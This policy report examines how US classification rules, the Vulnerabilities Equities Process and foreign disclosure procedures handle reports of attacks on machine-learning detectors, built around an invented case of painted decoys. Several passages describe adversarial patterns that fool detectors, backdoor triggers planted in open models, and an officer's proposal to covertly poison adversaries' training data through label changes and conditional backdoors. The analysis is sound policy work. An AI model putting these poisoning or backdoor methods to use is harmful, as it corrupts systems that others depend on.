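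Removing the secret field may not be enough to make the report unclassified. Section 1.7(e) allows classification by compilation, which means classifying a collection of unclassified facts because together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone. That connection must itself meet the standards for classification. Suppose the analyst deletes "18 of 24" but leaves the model version, the height, a picture of the pattern and the words "suspected evasion". An opponent who read these facts together could infer that the pattern probably fools version 3 from 1,500 metres, even though each fact might be harmless in a separate document.

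Compilation becomes a larger concern as reports accumulate. Forty crews might each record the unclassified height and time of day of a flight on which the detector performed badly. A database of all 40 flights could show that the detector fails when the sun is low, which no single crew had noticed. That pattern would help both testers and opponents, and an official could reasonably classify it. The compilation rule does not cover a collection of facts that reveals nothing new.

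### How much the government over-classifies

Over-classification is difficult to measure partly because national policy does not define it. The DoD Inspector General used a working definition from ISOO, under which information is over-classified if it is marked as classified but fails one or more of the standards in section 1.1 of the order. To apply that definition, an inspector has to judge whether release would cause damage, which is much harder than checking whether a document has a date and a list of sources.

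Congress asked for such checks in the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which President Obama signed in October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The act required inspectors general to evaluate their agencies and look for practices that cause persistent misclassification. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency summarised the resulting reviews from 2013 and 2016. *Managing Sensitive Information*, published in 2006 by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, provides an earlier comparison. The table compares some of these results with those of ISOO's inspections for fiscal year 2024.

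| Documents reviewed | Number | With marking errors or discrepancies | With wrong or doubtful classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2006 | 111 | 92 (83%) | 29 (26%) |
| Department of Defense, 2013 | 220 | 70% | 23 (about 10%) |
| Department of Energy, 2013 | 231 | 65% | Not counted separately |
| Department of Energy, 2016 | 232 | 153 (66%) | 17 (7%), including wrong declassification instructions |
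| State Department, 2013 | 34 | Not given | 1 (3%) |
| US Agency for International Development, 2013 | 21 | 16 (76%) | 0 |
| Five agencies, fiscal year 2024 | 161 | 34% | Not counted separately |

Marking errors are far more common than wrong decisions about secrecy, so the 70 and 83 per cent figures should not be used as rates of over-classification. The last column is a closer measure, but the 2006 sample was not random and came from only five offices. The Pentagon's 23 documents in 2013 also include some that inspectors called "misclassified", which could mean they were marked too low.

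The reviews could also have missed a lot. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* criticised the Pentagon's 2013 review for examining mainly how staff classify information, rather than whether the information deserves secrecy. The criticism is strong, because an inspector who checks only the procedure will find nothing wrong if the drone programme's guide classifies the weather as Secret and the analyst copies that marking correctly.

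The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel does review the substance of classification decisions, and it can overrule agencies. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, in fiscal year 2024 the panel ruled on 33 documents that agencies had refused to release in full. It declassified 20 completely and 6 in part. Agencies therefore keep some secrets for too long, but these figures don't give a general rate, because requesters choose which refusals to appeal. Some of the documents also concerned events as old as American involvement in Laos in 1961, so the original decisions to classify them may have been right at the time.

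Officials who supervise the classification system have little doubt that overclassification is a serious problem. In August 2025 ISOO's director wrote to the president that "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification" were among the problems eroding public trust and putting national security at risk. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a discussion among board members and others about how chronic over-classification slows intelligence sharing as threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea grow. These are informed opinions from people who see many cases, but neither document estimates how much information is wrongly classified.

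The last government-wide counts of classification decisions are for fiscal year 2017, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026). Agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or roughly 840 copied decisions for each new one. An unnecessary entry in a classification guide can therefore spread to a great many documents, though nobody can say how many. ISOO stopped publishing totals after the 2017 counts because the agencies' data were so poor.

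None of these figures counts reports of attacks on AI systems separately, so they cannot show how often officials over-classify such reports. The rate could be higher than for other information, because few classification guides written before learned detectors existed are likely to distinguish a model's general weakness from its performance on a mission. It could also be lower, because many of these reports describe real vulnerabilities in weapons in use.

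### Why an analyst marks too high

On paper, the order discourages both negligent disclosure of classified information and negligent classification that violates the rules. Staff can face a reprimand, suspension without pay, removal or loss of access for either. Unauthorised disclosure can also bring criminal penalties.

Nobody seems to have been punished for an unnecessary marking. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency found that no inspector general, in either round of reviews, had reported a sanction for an improper classification decision. The 2010 act also allows cash awards for accurate classification, and no inspector general reported one. The lack of sanctions covers markings that were too low as well as too high, so the reviews do not show that agencies routinely punish low markings as such. Classifiers probably fear a leak more than a penalty for the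 marking itself.

An analyst who leaves "18 of 24" unclassified can expect blame if the opponent learns the figure, because each derivative decision must identify the person who made it. If the same analyst marks the weather Secret, an engineer at another company may never receive the report and won't know to complain. Marking everything at one level is also quicker than judging each fact, which matters to an analyst with several more reports to finish.

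Software might save some of that time by helping analysts with the portion marking of each sentence. *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026) reports that the Public Interest Declassification Board discussed a briefing on the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment. However, software that relied on a guide with broad entries would apply those entries to more documents, and faster.

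The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify and awards for staff who successfully challenge a marking. Awards look easier to introduce, since the 2010 act already permits them. Penalties would require someone to decide what counts as over-classification, which the inspectors general have struggled to do.

### Challenging a marking

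Under the order, anyone with authorised access who believes in good faith that a marking is wrong is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. The challenger sends a formal challenge in writing to an official with original classification authority over the information, who must answer in writing within 60 days. The agency must provide for an impartial review and protect the challenger from retribution. A challenger who loses can appeal to the interagency panel.

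In 2013 only 37.5 per cent of the Pentagon guides that inspectors reviewed told readers how to challenge a marking. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency reports that 103 of 109 guides had some such guidance by the time of the DoD Inspector General's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2016). Of 1,988 classifiers surveyed, 83 per cent knew that the department encouraged challenges, but only 135, about 7 per cent, said they had questioned a marking, formally or informally. Many of the others may have seen nothing to question.

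Appeals are much rarer. According to ISOO, the panel received and decided one in fiscal year 2024, from a person with access to classified information at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the agency's classification but told it to mark the portions of the material in more detail. A similar result would suit the drone report, because the success rate would stay Secret but the analyst would no longer have to treat the weather and the name of the technique as secret.

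An engineer without a clearance cannot use this procedure, because only people with authorised access can bring a challenge. The engineer can ask the agency for a mandatory declassification review and eventually appeal to the same panel, but would first need to know enough about the record to ask for it. The wait could also be long. In fiscal year 2024 the panel received 34 appeals of this kind, decided 14 and closed 44 without a decision. About 1,200 were left pending, which would take around 50 years to clear if appeals kept arriving and closing at the same rates.

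## Whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers machine-learning weaknesses

Classifying "18 of 24" as Secret determines who may read the figure, but not whether to warn other companies whose detectors the same paint might fool. For software flaws, the United States has a separate procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which agencies decide together whether to tell a product's maker about a newly found flaw or keep it for government use. An equity is an agency's stake in that decision. For example, the National Security Agency (NSA) might want to use a flaw to read foreign communications, while the Department of Homeland Security wants the maker to repair it because American hospitals run the same software.

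The officials who designed the Vulnerabilities Equities Process had software in mind. Its wording clearly covers bugs in the programs that run AI models and probably covers some hidden backdoors in the models themselves. The process is poorly suited to patterns that fool image detectors, and officials would probably never make a decision about the invented decoys under it.

### From discovery to decision

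The government created the process in 2010 but kept its existence classified until 2014. That year Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic. Intelligence officials denied it and, to support their denial, revealed that they had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, agencies had failed to follow that process in its first years. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, told the newsletter that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found, and was doing so internally.

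The public rules are in the U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter. It sets out these steps:

1. An agency that finds a flaw checks that it is both "newly discovered" and not "publicly known".
2. The agency sends the secretariat, which the NSA runs, a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or restrict it.
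3. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
4. Any agency that claims an equity has five business days to accept the recommendation or object.
5. If an agency objects, experts from both sides have seven business days to discuss the flaw and look for agreement.
6. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if its members cannot agree. They come from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce.
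7. An agency with an equity can contest the board's decision, which then goes to the National Security Council.
8. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw informs the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to restrict, the board reassesses it every year until the government discloses the flaw or it otherwise becomes public or harmless.

A disputed flaw could therefore take 13 business days to reach the board, which normally meets once a month. The invented decoys stood in the fields for three weeks, or 15 business days, so the opponent might have packed them up before the board discussed them. Zero Day describes a faster procedure for withheld flaws that criminals or foreign states have begun to exploit. Members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose the flaw.

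The board has to consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker would release a fix that users would install. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, taking into account whether another method would do the same job. It also considers relations with industry and foreign partners.

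The default is to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. The White House said in 2017 that it wanted this exception to preserve "some select capability" against very capable opponents whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered, without increasing the risk that known flaws would harm ordinary users.

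The board also has options between disclosure and secrecy. It can give certain organisations protective advice without describing the flaw, limit how the government uses the flaw, tell US and allied government bodies about it at a classified level, or inform the vendor indirectly. In the invented case, officials might tell allied air forces about the paint in a classified message, or they might advise detector makers, without explaining why, to add an infrared camera.

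### The conditions for entry

The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A newly discovered vulnerability is generally a zero-day (a flaw that neither the vendor nor the public knows about) that the government has found since 16 February 2010, when the first version of the process took effect.

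A flaw counts as "publicly known" if information about it is in the public domain or if the vendor is aware of it. A bug that only the vendor's engineers have learned about, in confidence, is therefore "publicly known".

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and companies handle newly found flaws, has worked out how narrow these conditions are. Its *Vulnerability Equities Process* describes a flaw by whether each of six events has happened: the vendor learns of it, the vendor prepares a fix, users install the fix, the public learns of the flaw, somebody publishes a way to exploit it, and attackers use it. The equities process applies to only two of the possible combinations, those in which none of the first five events has happened. Yet the flaw can remain useful for offence in 24 combinations, because it keeps working until users install a fix.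 This difference matters for learned models because a published pattern that nobody knows how to defend against would be outside the process from the day of publication but might still work years later.

Two exclusions in the charter may also apply to attacks on AI. One covers the misuse of a device's available features to make it operate in a non-standard way. The other covers the discovery that a device or system has "no inherent security features by design", such as a factory controller designed to execute every command without requiring a password.

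Annex C, which is classified, sets out further exceptions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations. Zero Day reports that the exempt flaws include those that agencies buy under a nondisclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. Agencies must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there are. The public text does not show whether Annex C mentions attacks on AI. If an ally had supplied the decoy report under such a memorandum, the report might be exempt however the rest of the charter is interpreted.

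### Four examples

The table separates what the public wording settles from what officials would have to interpret. It leaves out Annex C, which could change any of the results.

| Example | Settled by the wording | Left to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in a model-serving library | In scope if neither the maker nor the public knows about it | Very little |
| Hidden backdoor in a widely used open model | In scope if it is a weakness in a system's component and the publisher is unaware of it | Whether a publisher that planted the backdoor counts as an "aware" vendor; who the vendor is for altered copies |
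| Pattern that fools many image detectors | Out of scope if researchers have published the pattern | Whether a new pattern is a new vulnerability; whether the exclusions apply; who the vendor is |
| Invented decoy case | Out of scope once the detector's maker knows | Whether the paint exploits a vulnerability at all; whether other makers' detectors need separate decisions |

A model-serving library is ordinary software that loads a trained model and passes requests to it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that existing practice handles programming mistakes in machine-learning software without trouble, such as a memory error in Google's TensorFlow. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added bugs in Ray and MLflow, two tools for running and managing models, to its catalog of flaws that attackers have exploited (*Policy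 Pulse*, 2026). Both bugs already had public identification numbers, so they could no longer enter the VEP. If an American agency had found either bug before the software's developers did, the agency would have had to submit it unless a secret exception applied.

Suppose an agency examines a popular, freely downloadable vehicle detector and finds a backdoor that makes it ignore any vehicle with a small yellow square on its roof. The backdoor fits the definition of a vulnerability well, because the model is a component of every system that uses it and the square lets an attacker defeat those systems. It is a new vulnerability even though researchers have written about backdoors for years, just as a new memory error in a particular product is new despite years of writing about memory errors. Neither exclusion seems to apply, since a secret trigger is not really an available feature.

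A harder problem is that whether a backdoor qualifies depends on who planted it. If an outsider slipped poisoned pictures into the training data, the publisher doesn't know about the backdoor, and it qualifies. If the publisher planted it, then the publisher, as the vendor, is aware of it, and a literal reading would treat it as publicly known. The process would then exclude one of the most dangerous kinds of backdoor. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted this, and an agency could reasonably decide that "vendor" means a company that would fix the flaw if it knew, but the public definition does not say so.

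An honest publisher could not repair every copy either. Spring and colleagues use the example of Faster R-CNN, a method for detecting objects in pictures. Its inventors released versions in MATLAB and Python, and other programmers then produced several more. Tracking all the models built from them would be difficult. An agency can tell the obvious vendor, the original publisher, about a backdoor, but companies that have altered and renamed the model may never hear about it.

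The same paper discusses a real T-shirt pattern that stopped two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from recognising the wearer. The researchers who designed it published their results, so it cannot enter the VEP. It is less clear whether the VEP would cover a new pattern that an agency developed in its own laboratory.

On a broad reading, the vulnerability is the general tendency of learned models to fail on carefully designed inputs, which researchers have described since 2004, and a new pattern only demonstrates it again. On a narrow reading, each new pattern that defeats a particular model is a separate vulnerability. The rules for CVE numbers, which security staff use to identify individual flaws, partly support both readings. Two web browsers with the same type of mistake get separate numbers, because each maker can fix its own. But a method that nobody can use securely gets a single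 number, however many products rely on it. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, the standard technique of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors.

The narrow reading of "publicly known" makes more sense for the VEP. Under the broad reading, almost every way of fooling a machine-learning model would count as publicly known from the start, including patterns that no outsider had discovered.

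An agency that wanted to keep the pattern secret could instead argue that one of the exclusions applies. It might say that a camera is supposed to record whatever is in front of it, so someone who wears the pattern on a shirt is only misusing an available feature. It might also say that the detector lacks security features by design, because nobody trained it to resist such patterns. These arguments are plausible for a program that sorts holiday photographs but much weaker for a detector used to guard a fence, because its owner bought it to detect people who are trying not to be seen.

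In the invented decoy example, officials would first have to decide whether the detector is flawed, and they cannot do that until somebody runs the blind test with people. If the paint fools only the software, the detector's weakness fits the definition of a vulnerability because it damages the integrity of the drone's information. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as a model's security policy, which an attacker violates by pushing the rate higher. If the drone's contract allowed the detector to mislabel one decoy in ten, the error rate for plain decoys, 2 of 24, would be within the limit, and the rate for patterned ones would be far above it.

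Even then, the case would probably leave the process quickly. The air force wants its detector fixed, so it has to tell the manufacturer what went wrong. Once the manufacturer knows, the flaw counts as publicly known, even though the report is still Secret and the public has heard nothing.

The same paint may also fool detectors from other manufacturers. Officials could treat this as one vulnerability and tell only one company, or they could treat each detector as a separate product, in which case someone has to test the others and submit a new case for each one that fails. The charter does not specify which approach to use, and a busy agency would have good reason to prefer the first because it requires less work.

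### What CVE numbers for learned flaws would involve

Spring and colleagues' paper is a thought experiment about what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. These numbers affect which flaws agencies patch. When US rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, staff usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE number.

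The paper first considers assigning CVE numbers to flaws in algorithms. The CERT Coordination Center had already published a note warning that an attacker can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give wrong answers, but had not assigned the problem a CVE number. The paper concludes that the CVE rules appear to require one. Several of the paper's authors and the center's analysts nevertheless thought the problem was a general category of weakness, partly because nobody owns gradient descent or can issue a fix for it. If professionals who handle vulnerabilities every day disagree about this, the agencies in the VEP could easily disagree too.

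Scoring the flaw was no easier. The usual severity scale runs from 0 to 10 and reflects the worst case an analyst can reasonably expect, but an algorithm used for many purposes has no single worst case. An attacker might reach the model over a network, automate the attack, and succeed without a login or any action by the user. The model might be steering a car, so an error could spread beyond the software and cause a crash. These assumptions give the maximum score of 10, which is probably unreasonable, according to the paper. The VEP's board would have the same trouble judging a pattern's severity if it did not know which systems the pattern defeats.

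The second version of the experiment assigns CVE numbers to trained models instead. This produces more useful advice, because an analyst who knows the model and the pattern can suggest a particular defence. Against the T-shirt, a site could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. But according to the research the paper relied on, no trained model could resist an attacker who knew its defences, so every model on the market would have carried at least one unresolved CVE number.

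A flaw in Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face, may already be a precedent. The flaw received a CVE number in 2019, and Apple fixed it by improving the learned models. Apple controlled both the model and the phone, so it could retrain the model and update the phones. The manufacturer of the drone's detector may have similar control, which would make the flaw in the invented case easier to repair than one in an open model with thousands of copies.

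Spring and colleagues also noted that security researchers usually warn a vendor and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish, while researchers who attack learned models tend to publish without warning anyone. Under the charter, an attack counts as publicly known once it is published, so the board never weighs it. The process could therefore apply mainly to unpublished attacks that government staff discover, including those they observe on a battlefield.

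### Disclosing a learned flaw or keeping it

Disclosing a software bug usually helps because the maker can release a patch. Repairing a model can take much longer because engineers have to collect new pictures, retrain the model, and check that it still recognises everything else. Schuyler Moore used a figure of six months when describing how an enemy could outpace a new model. If a repair took that long, attackers who read about the weakness could exploit it in the meantime. Retraining might also fail to remove the weakness.

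That attacks can transfer between models is a strong argument on the other side. Companies can search their products for a faulty piece of code, but the same pattern may defeat two detectors that share no code, so their makers need the pattern itself to test for the weakness.

The board also has to estimate whether an opponent will find the flaw independently. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study of software flaws that a seller had made available to the US government. The flaws generally lasted seven years or more before somebody reported them to the maker or the maker unknowingly removed them. In the invented decoy example, the government never has exclusive knowledge of the flaw, because the opponent painted the decoys.

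A government that wants to use the same methods has another reason to keep them secret. In a June 2025 article for the Lieber Institute, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States covertly poison the data behind its adversaries' military AI. The operations would fall under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress for covert action. Conti suggests changing the labels on training data, adding small distortions over a long period, or planting a backdoor that operates only in certain conditions. Using an engineer who works for the adversary would be the riskiest method but the most likely to succeed. An enemy drone might then misidentify American equipment, and enemy commanders might stop trusting their systems.

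Conti acknowledges that corrupted data may only make errors more likely, that the adversary may keep using a damaged system, and that the adversary could blame the United States if that system killed civilians. The article also describes the United States as particularly vulnerable to poisoning because its military and defence-related systems rely on open-source, commercial or foreign-derived datasets. The article is one officer's opinion and is not evidence that the government has carried out such an operation.

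A conflict could arise if an intelligence agency found a way to get false labels past the checks on a public collection of vehicle pictures. The agency might want to use the weakness against a foreign army that trains on those pictures. The Pentagon's own engineers may train on them too, and would want to fix the weakness at once.

The VEP exists to resolve disputes like this, and the gap might qualify because the charter's examples of weaknesses include poor security procedures and internal controls. But the agency could argue that the operation falls under the classified exceptions. If the agency instead bribed an engineer to change the labels, there might be no product flaw to submit.

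The case for keeping the invented decoys secret from detector makers is weaker. The United States has an interest in repairing its own drone and little to gain from preserving the flaw. That could change if American engineers found that the paint also fooled the opponent's drones. The air force might then want to paint its own decoys the same way.

### What the disclosure figures reveal

The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public through the process in fiscal year 2023, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Of these, 29 were initial submissions and 10 were reconsiderations of cases from earlier years. The intelligence agencies do not collect information on whether vendors then patched them.

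The law calls for public appendices going back to 2018, but when Zero Day reported the figures in early 2025, only the 2023 appendix was available. It omitted the number of patched vulnerabilities, which the law also requires. That number would be especially useful for judging learned flaws, because the main doubt about disclosing them is whether a repair will follow.

Officials have previously said that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities they review. If the 39 disclosures were exactly 90 per cent of the board's decisions that year, it would have withheld about four vulnerabilities. Readers cannot check this because the appendix gives neither the total nor the number withheld. The appendix also omits the exempt flaws, and it does not describe the 39 disclosed ones, so readers cannot tell whether any of those concerned AI.

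An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, told Zero Day that the public does not know how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubted that the board can estimate risk reliably, since even Microsoft struggles to find out which medical devices or banking machines contain its code. An agency trying to determine which detectors a painted pattern might fool would have even less information.

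The only part of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process set by law is the duty to report to Congress. A president can change the rest, provided that the intelligence committees receive notice. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zero Day that the default could easily become keeping a flaw secret unless there is a reason to disclose it.

The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a research institute, observed that the public knew little about how most other states decided whether to disclose flaws. Britain published an outline of its process in 2018. GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest and periodically reviews decisions to keep a flaw secret. The outline exempts flaws in software that its maker no longer supports, because nobody would patch them. A similar argument could exempt an attack on a training method that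 has no owner, but the outline concerns software and does not settle that case.

### Flaws that AI finds

In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Healey and Daniel argue that AI will uncover so many vulnerabilities that the United States must move beyond its present process for deciding which to retain for offensive operations. Daniel's experience makes the warning more credible, since the original process failed for several years even without so many to handle.

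A surge in submissions could make the charter's deadlines hard to meet. If agencies submitted 1,000 flaws a year, about four would arrive each working day. With five business days to respond, every agency would have around 20 open cases at a time, not counting disputes that go to discussion or wait for the monthly board. Nobody outside the government knows how many submissions the process handles now, but 39 disclosures in a year suggest far fewer than 1,000.

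Rapid7, which sells security products, has also called for updates to the process. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues for replacing fragmented, reactive disclosure with a coordinated national and international effort. The government has set up Gold Eagle, which *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes as a clearinghouse to help government and industry manage the growing number of flaws that AI discovers.

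Even with a faster process for software bugs, the government would need to decide whether a painted decoy exploits a vulnerability and when a new attack on a known weakness counts as a new discovery. It would also need to decide whom to warn when many companies are exposed and none can fix the problem for the others.

In December 2026 the government and two AI developers had to deal with a flaw of this sort. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that they disclosed their findings to the US government. On 2 December the NSA urged everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems to switch to newer cryptographic standards faster, starting at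 once. It did not name the companies or the affected algorithms.

The companies identified themselves three days later, but withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, understood that there had been a substantial advance against at least one widely used system, but said nobody had shared the discovery with it. Browser and infrastructure companies brought forward their own changes anyway.

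The Hacker News does not mention the VEP, and it is unclear whether the charter would cover these findings. The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a vulnerability, which would include a report from a company, but its definition of "newly discovered" refers to flaws that the government discovers. Like the problem with gradient descent, the cryptographic weaknesses lie in mathematics that many products share and no single vendor controls.

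The response was close to one of the charter's intermediate options, which is to give protective advice without describing the flaw. Companies could act on the warning without knowing what was wrong because cryptographers already had replacement standards that the findings did not affect. Makers of image detectors have no comparable replacement. If a warning about the invented decoys left out the pattern, it could still advise these makers to test their models on painted vehicles and add another kind of sensor, but they would have to guess which pattern to paint.

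## Releasing the report to allies

One option under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is to tell allied governments about a flaw at a classified level. In the invented case this could matter a great deal, because allied drones may be flying over the same painted decoys. But the process does not govern the release of the report. Before a US official can give a Secret report to another government, someone has to make a separate decision called foreign disclosure, and a marking on the report can rule out release before anyone considers it.

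### Markings that allow or block release

Besides its level, a report can carry markings called dissemination controls, which limit which people with clearances may receive it. Three matter most here:

- NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") bars release to any foreign government, international organisation or foreign citizen.
- REL TO, followed by a list of countries, allows release to those countries. A common list is the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.
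- ORCON ("originator controlled") means that anyone who wants to pass the report on must first ask the agency that wrote it.

*ICD 710*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, instructs writers to decide the classification level and dissemination controls separately, and to use the least restrictive controls that apply. The figure "18 of 24" may warrant a Secret classification and still be something the United States should share with Britain.

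An analyst who copies markings from a source can easily treat the two decisions as one. If an earlier report on the drone's detector was marked "Secret" and NOFORN, the new report gets both markings. A template that prints NOFORN on every page has the same effect. In either case, allies cannot read the report, even though nobody decided that they should not learn about the decoys.

The marking also keeps the report from allied officers who work inside American units. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5230.20* (2005) limits foreign nationals to information at or below the level that the United States may release to their governments, and forbids exceptions made only to accommodate their assignments. An exchange officer who helped to examine the drone's pictures might therefore be unable to read the report on what they showed.

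### Who decides on release

The main rules for releasing military information are in the National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1), which sets the highest level of classified information that officials may release to each country in each category. The Department of Defense carries out the policy through *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992). Officials must be satisfied that a release serves American foreign policy and military aims, that the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does, and that the benefit to the United States justifies the disclosure. They should release no more than the purpose requires.

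The analyst would take the report to a foreign disclosure officer. The Marine Corps Association's *Foreign Disclosure* describes these officers as a command's single point of contact for sharing information with foreign governments. They know what they may release themselves and what needs approval from elsewhere. The article advises Marines to involve them early, which is also good advice for a report on decoys. An officer who sees a draft can ask the analyst to move the sentence about intercepted messages into its own paragraph. This is much easier than separating the facts after several offices have copied them.

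*Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), from Congress's auditors at GAO, is the best recent account of how such decisions work. It mainly concerns arms sales, where about 7,000 cases a year are reviewed, so its figures are only a rough guide to how a single battlefield report would be handled. The disclosure officer first looks for a policy or an earlier decision that covers the same country and similar information. If one exists, approval is usually straightforward. One official estimated that more than 70 per cent of cases continue existing sales and are approved on that basis.

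If there is no precedent, the military department must adopt a new policy, ask specialised reviewers or refuse. A request for an exception to NDP-1 goes to the National Disclosure Policy Committee, whose members come from the State Department, the intelligence agencies, the military departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Any reviewer with a stake in the case can block the request, but officials told the auditors that they often try to rework a refused request into one that everyone can accept.

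Relying on precedent puts reports of attacks on AI at a disadvantage. An air force that has shared reports on inflatable tanks for decades can cite earlier decisions, but it may have none to cite for the first report that a learned detector fails on a certain pattern. GAO was told that the search for a precedent takes from a few days to a year, and that delays affect fewer than 10 per cent of requests, usually those involving new technology. Even a fast case could be too slow for the invented decoys, which stood in the fields for three weeks. A three-day search for a precedent, the committee's 10-day review and a week to prepare a releasable text would take 20 days.

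The Pentagon had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms to these procedures by May 2026 and was considering a system to track past policies and decisions. That system could be the most useful change for reports on AI, because an officer in one service could find out that another service had already released something similar. State Department officials warned the auditors that simply speeding up the reviews could weaken them.

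### Rewriting the report below a tear line

The officer can withhold the full report and still send allies a tear line, which is a version rewritten for readers with less access. The term also refers to the point in a report where the rewritten text begins. According to ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a directive from September 2012, a tear line gives the substance of the report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or other operational information. It must have less restrictive dissemination controls and, when possible, a lower classification. A tear line can therefore remain Secret and still be useful if its dissemination control changes from NOFORN to a list of allies.

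For the invented case, it might read: "An opponent is using vehicle decoys with a painted pattern. The pattern is suspected of causing automated detectors on aircraft to report missile launchers. Confirm detections with a second sensor." The word "suspected" has to stay, because the directive requires the rewritten facts and judgements to be consistent with the original. A writer who shortened the text to "the opponent has learned to defeat our software" would tell allies something the crew never established.

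The directive generally requires a tear line on intelligence reports that contain threat information, including those marked ORCON. If a report lacks one, or leaves out something a reader needs, an intelligence agency can ask the originator for it and suggest wording. The originator should answer a routine request within seven calendar days. The 24-hour deadline for urgent requests applies to imminent threats to Americans or the United States, so a threat to an ally's drones would not qualify on its own. An originator that refuses must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the head of the originator's agency. Agency heads can take unresolved disputes to the Director of National Intelligence.

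These duties apply to the intelligence agencies, including the intelligence branches of the armed forces, but not to everything a military unit writes. An air force intelligence office that reports the decoys as a new enemy method should normally add a tear line, but the directive does not apply if the squadron records the same event as a detector fault and sends it to the engineers. The crew's choice between "attack" and "software fault" can therefore affect whether anyone has to prepare a version that allies could read.

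### What three allies would receive

The table shows a plausible result for the invented case. Real ceilings differ by country and category of information, and a disclosure officer could reasonably decide otherwise.

| Recipient | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Close intelligence partner in the Five Eyes | A Secret report with the pattern, the height and lighting, the model version and both error rates, but not the statement about intercepted messages | Repeat the comparison on its own detectors and judge whether they do better or worse |
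| NATO member outside the Five Eyes | A Secret version with a drawing of the pattern and an approximate height, but no model version or error rates | Paint a truck and test its own detectors, without an American result to compare |
| Partner outside NATO, with no agreement on protecting US secrets | The three sentences of the tear line, once an official has found them unclassified and approved their release | Warn its crews, but not reproduce the attack |

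The second version may be nearly as useful to a tester as the first, because the tester mainly needs the pattern. The opponent already knows the pattern, having painted it. A drawing also avoids revealing how much detail the American camera can see. The error rates help an ally decide how urgently to act, but they describe the American detector, and the ally has to measure its own detector's error rates anyway.

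If the analyst had copied NOFORN onto the report, none of the three would receive anything until the originating agency agreed to change the marking or issue a tear line. A disclosure officer at another agency could not remove the marking. Allies also need US permission to pass the report on, so the Five Eyes partner would have to ask before sending the pattern to a detector manufacturer in a third country.

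Allies make similar decisions about what to send back to the United States. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes American allies reassessing their intelligence needs and moving towards greater autonomy. The article is not about attacks on AI, but American testers would have reason to worry if the trend extended to reports of such attacks, because an allied air force may be the first to encounter a new one.

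### Why the whole alliance receives less

NATO's own classification levels are, from lowest to highest, NATO Restricted, NATO Confidential, NATO Secret and Cosmic Top Secret. VTUSP's *Navrhy novych aktivit NATO STO podzim 2024* (2024), a Czech military research institute's list of proposed NATO research, uses the first three and has separate labels for "NATO Unclassified" and "NATO Public Release". An unclassified NATO paper is therefore not automatically public, and a catalog editor who obtained one would still need permission to use it.

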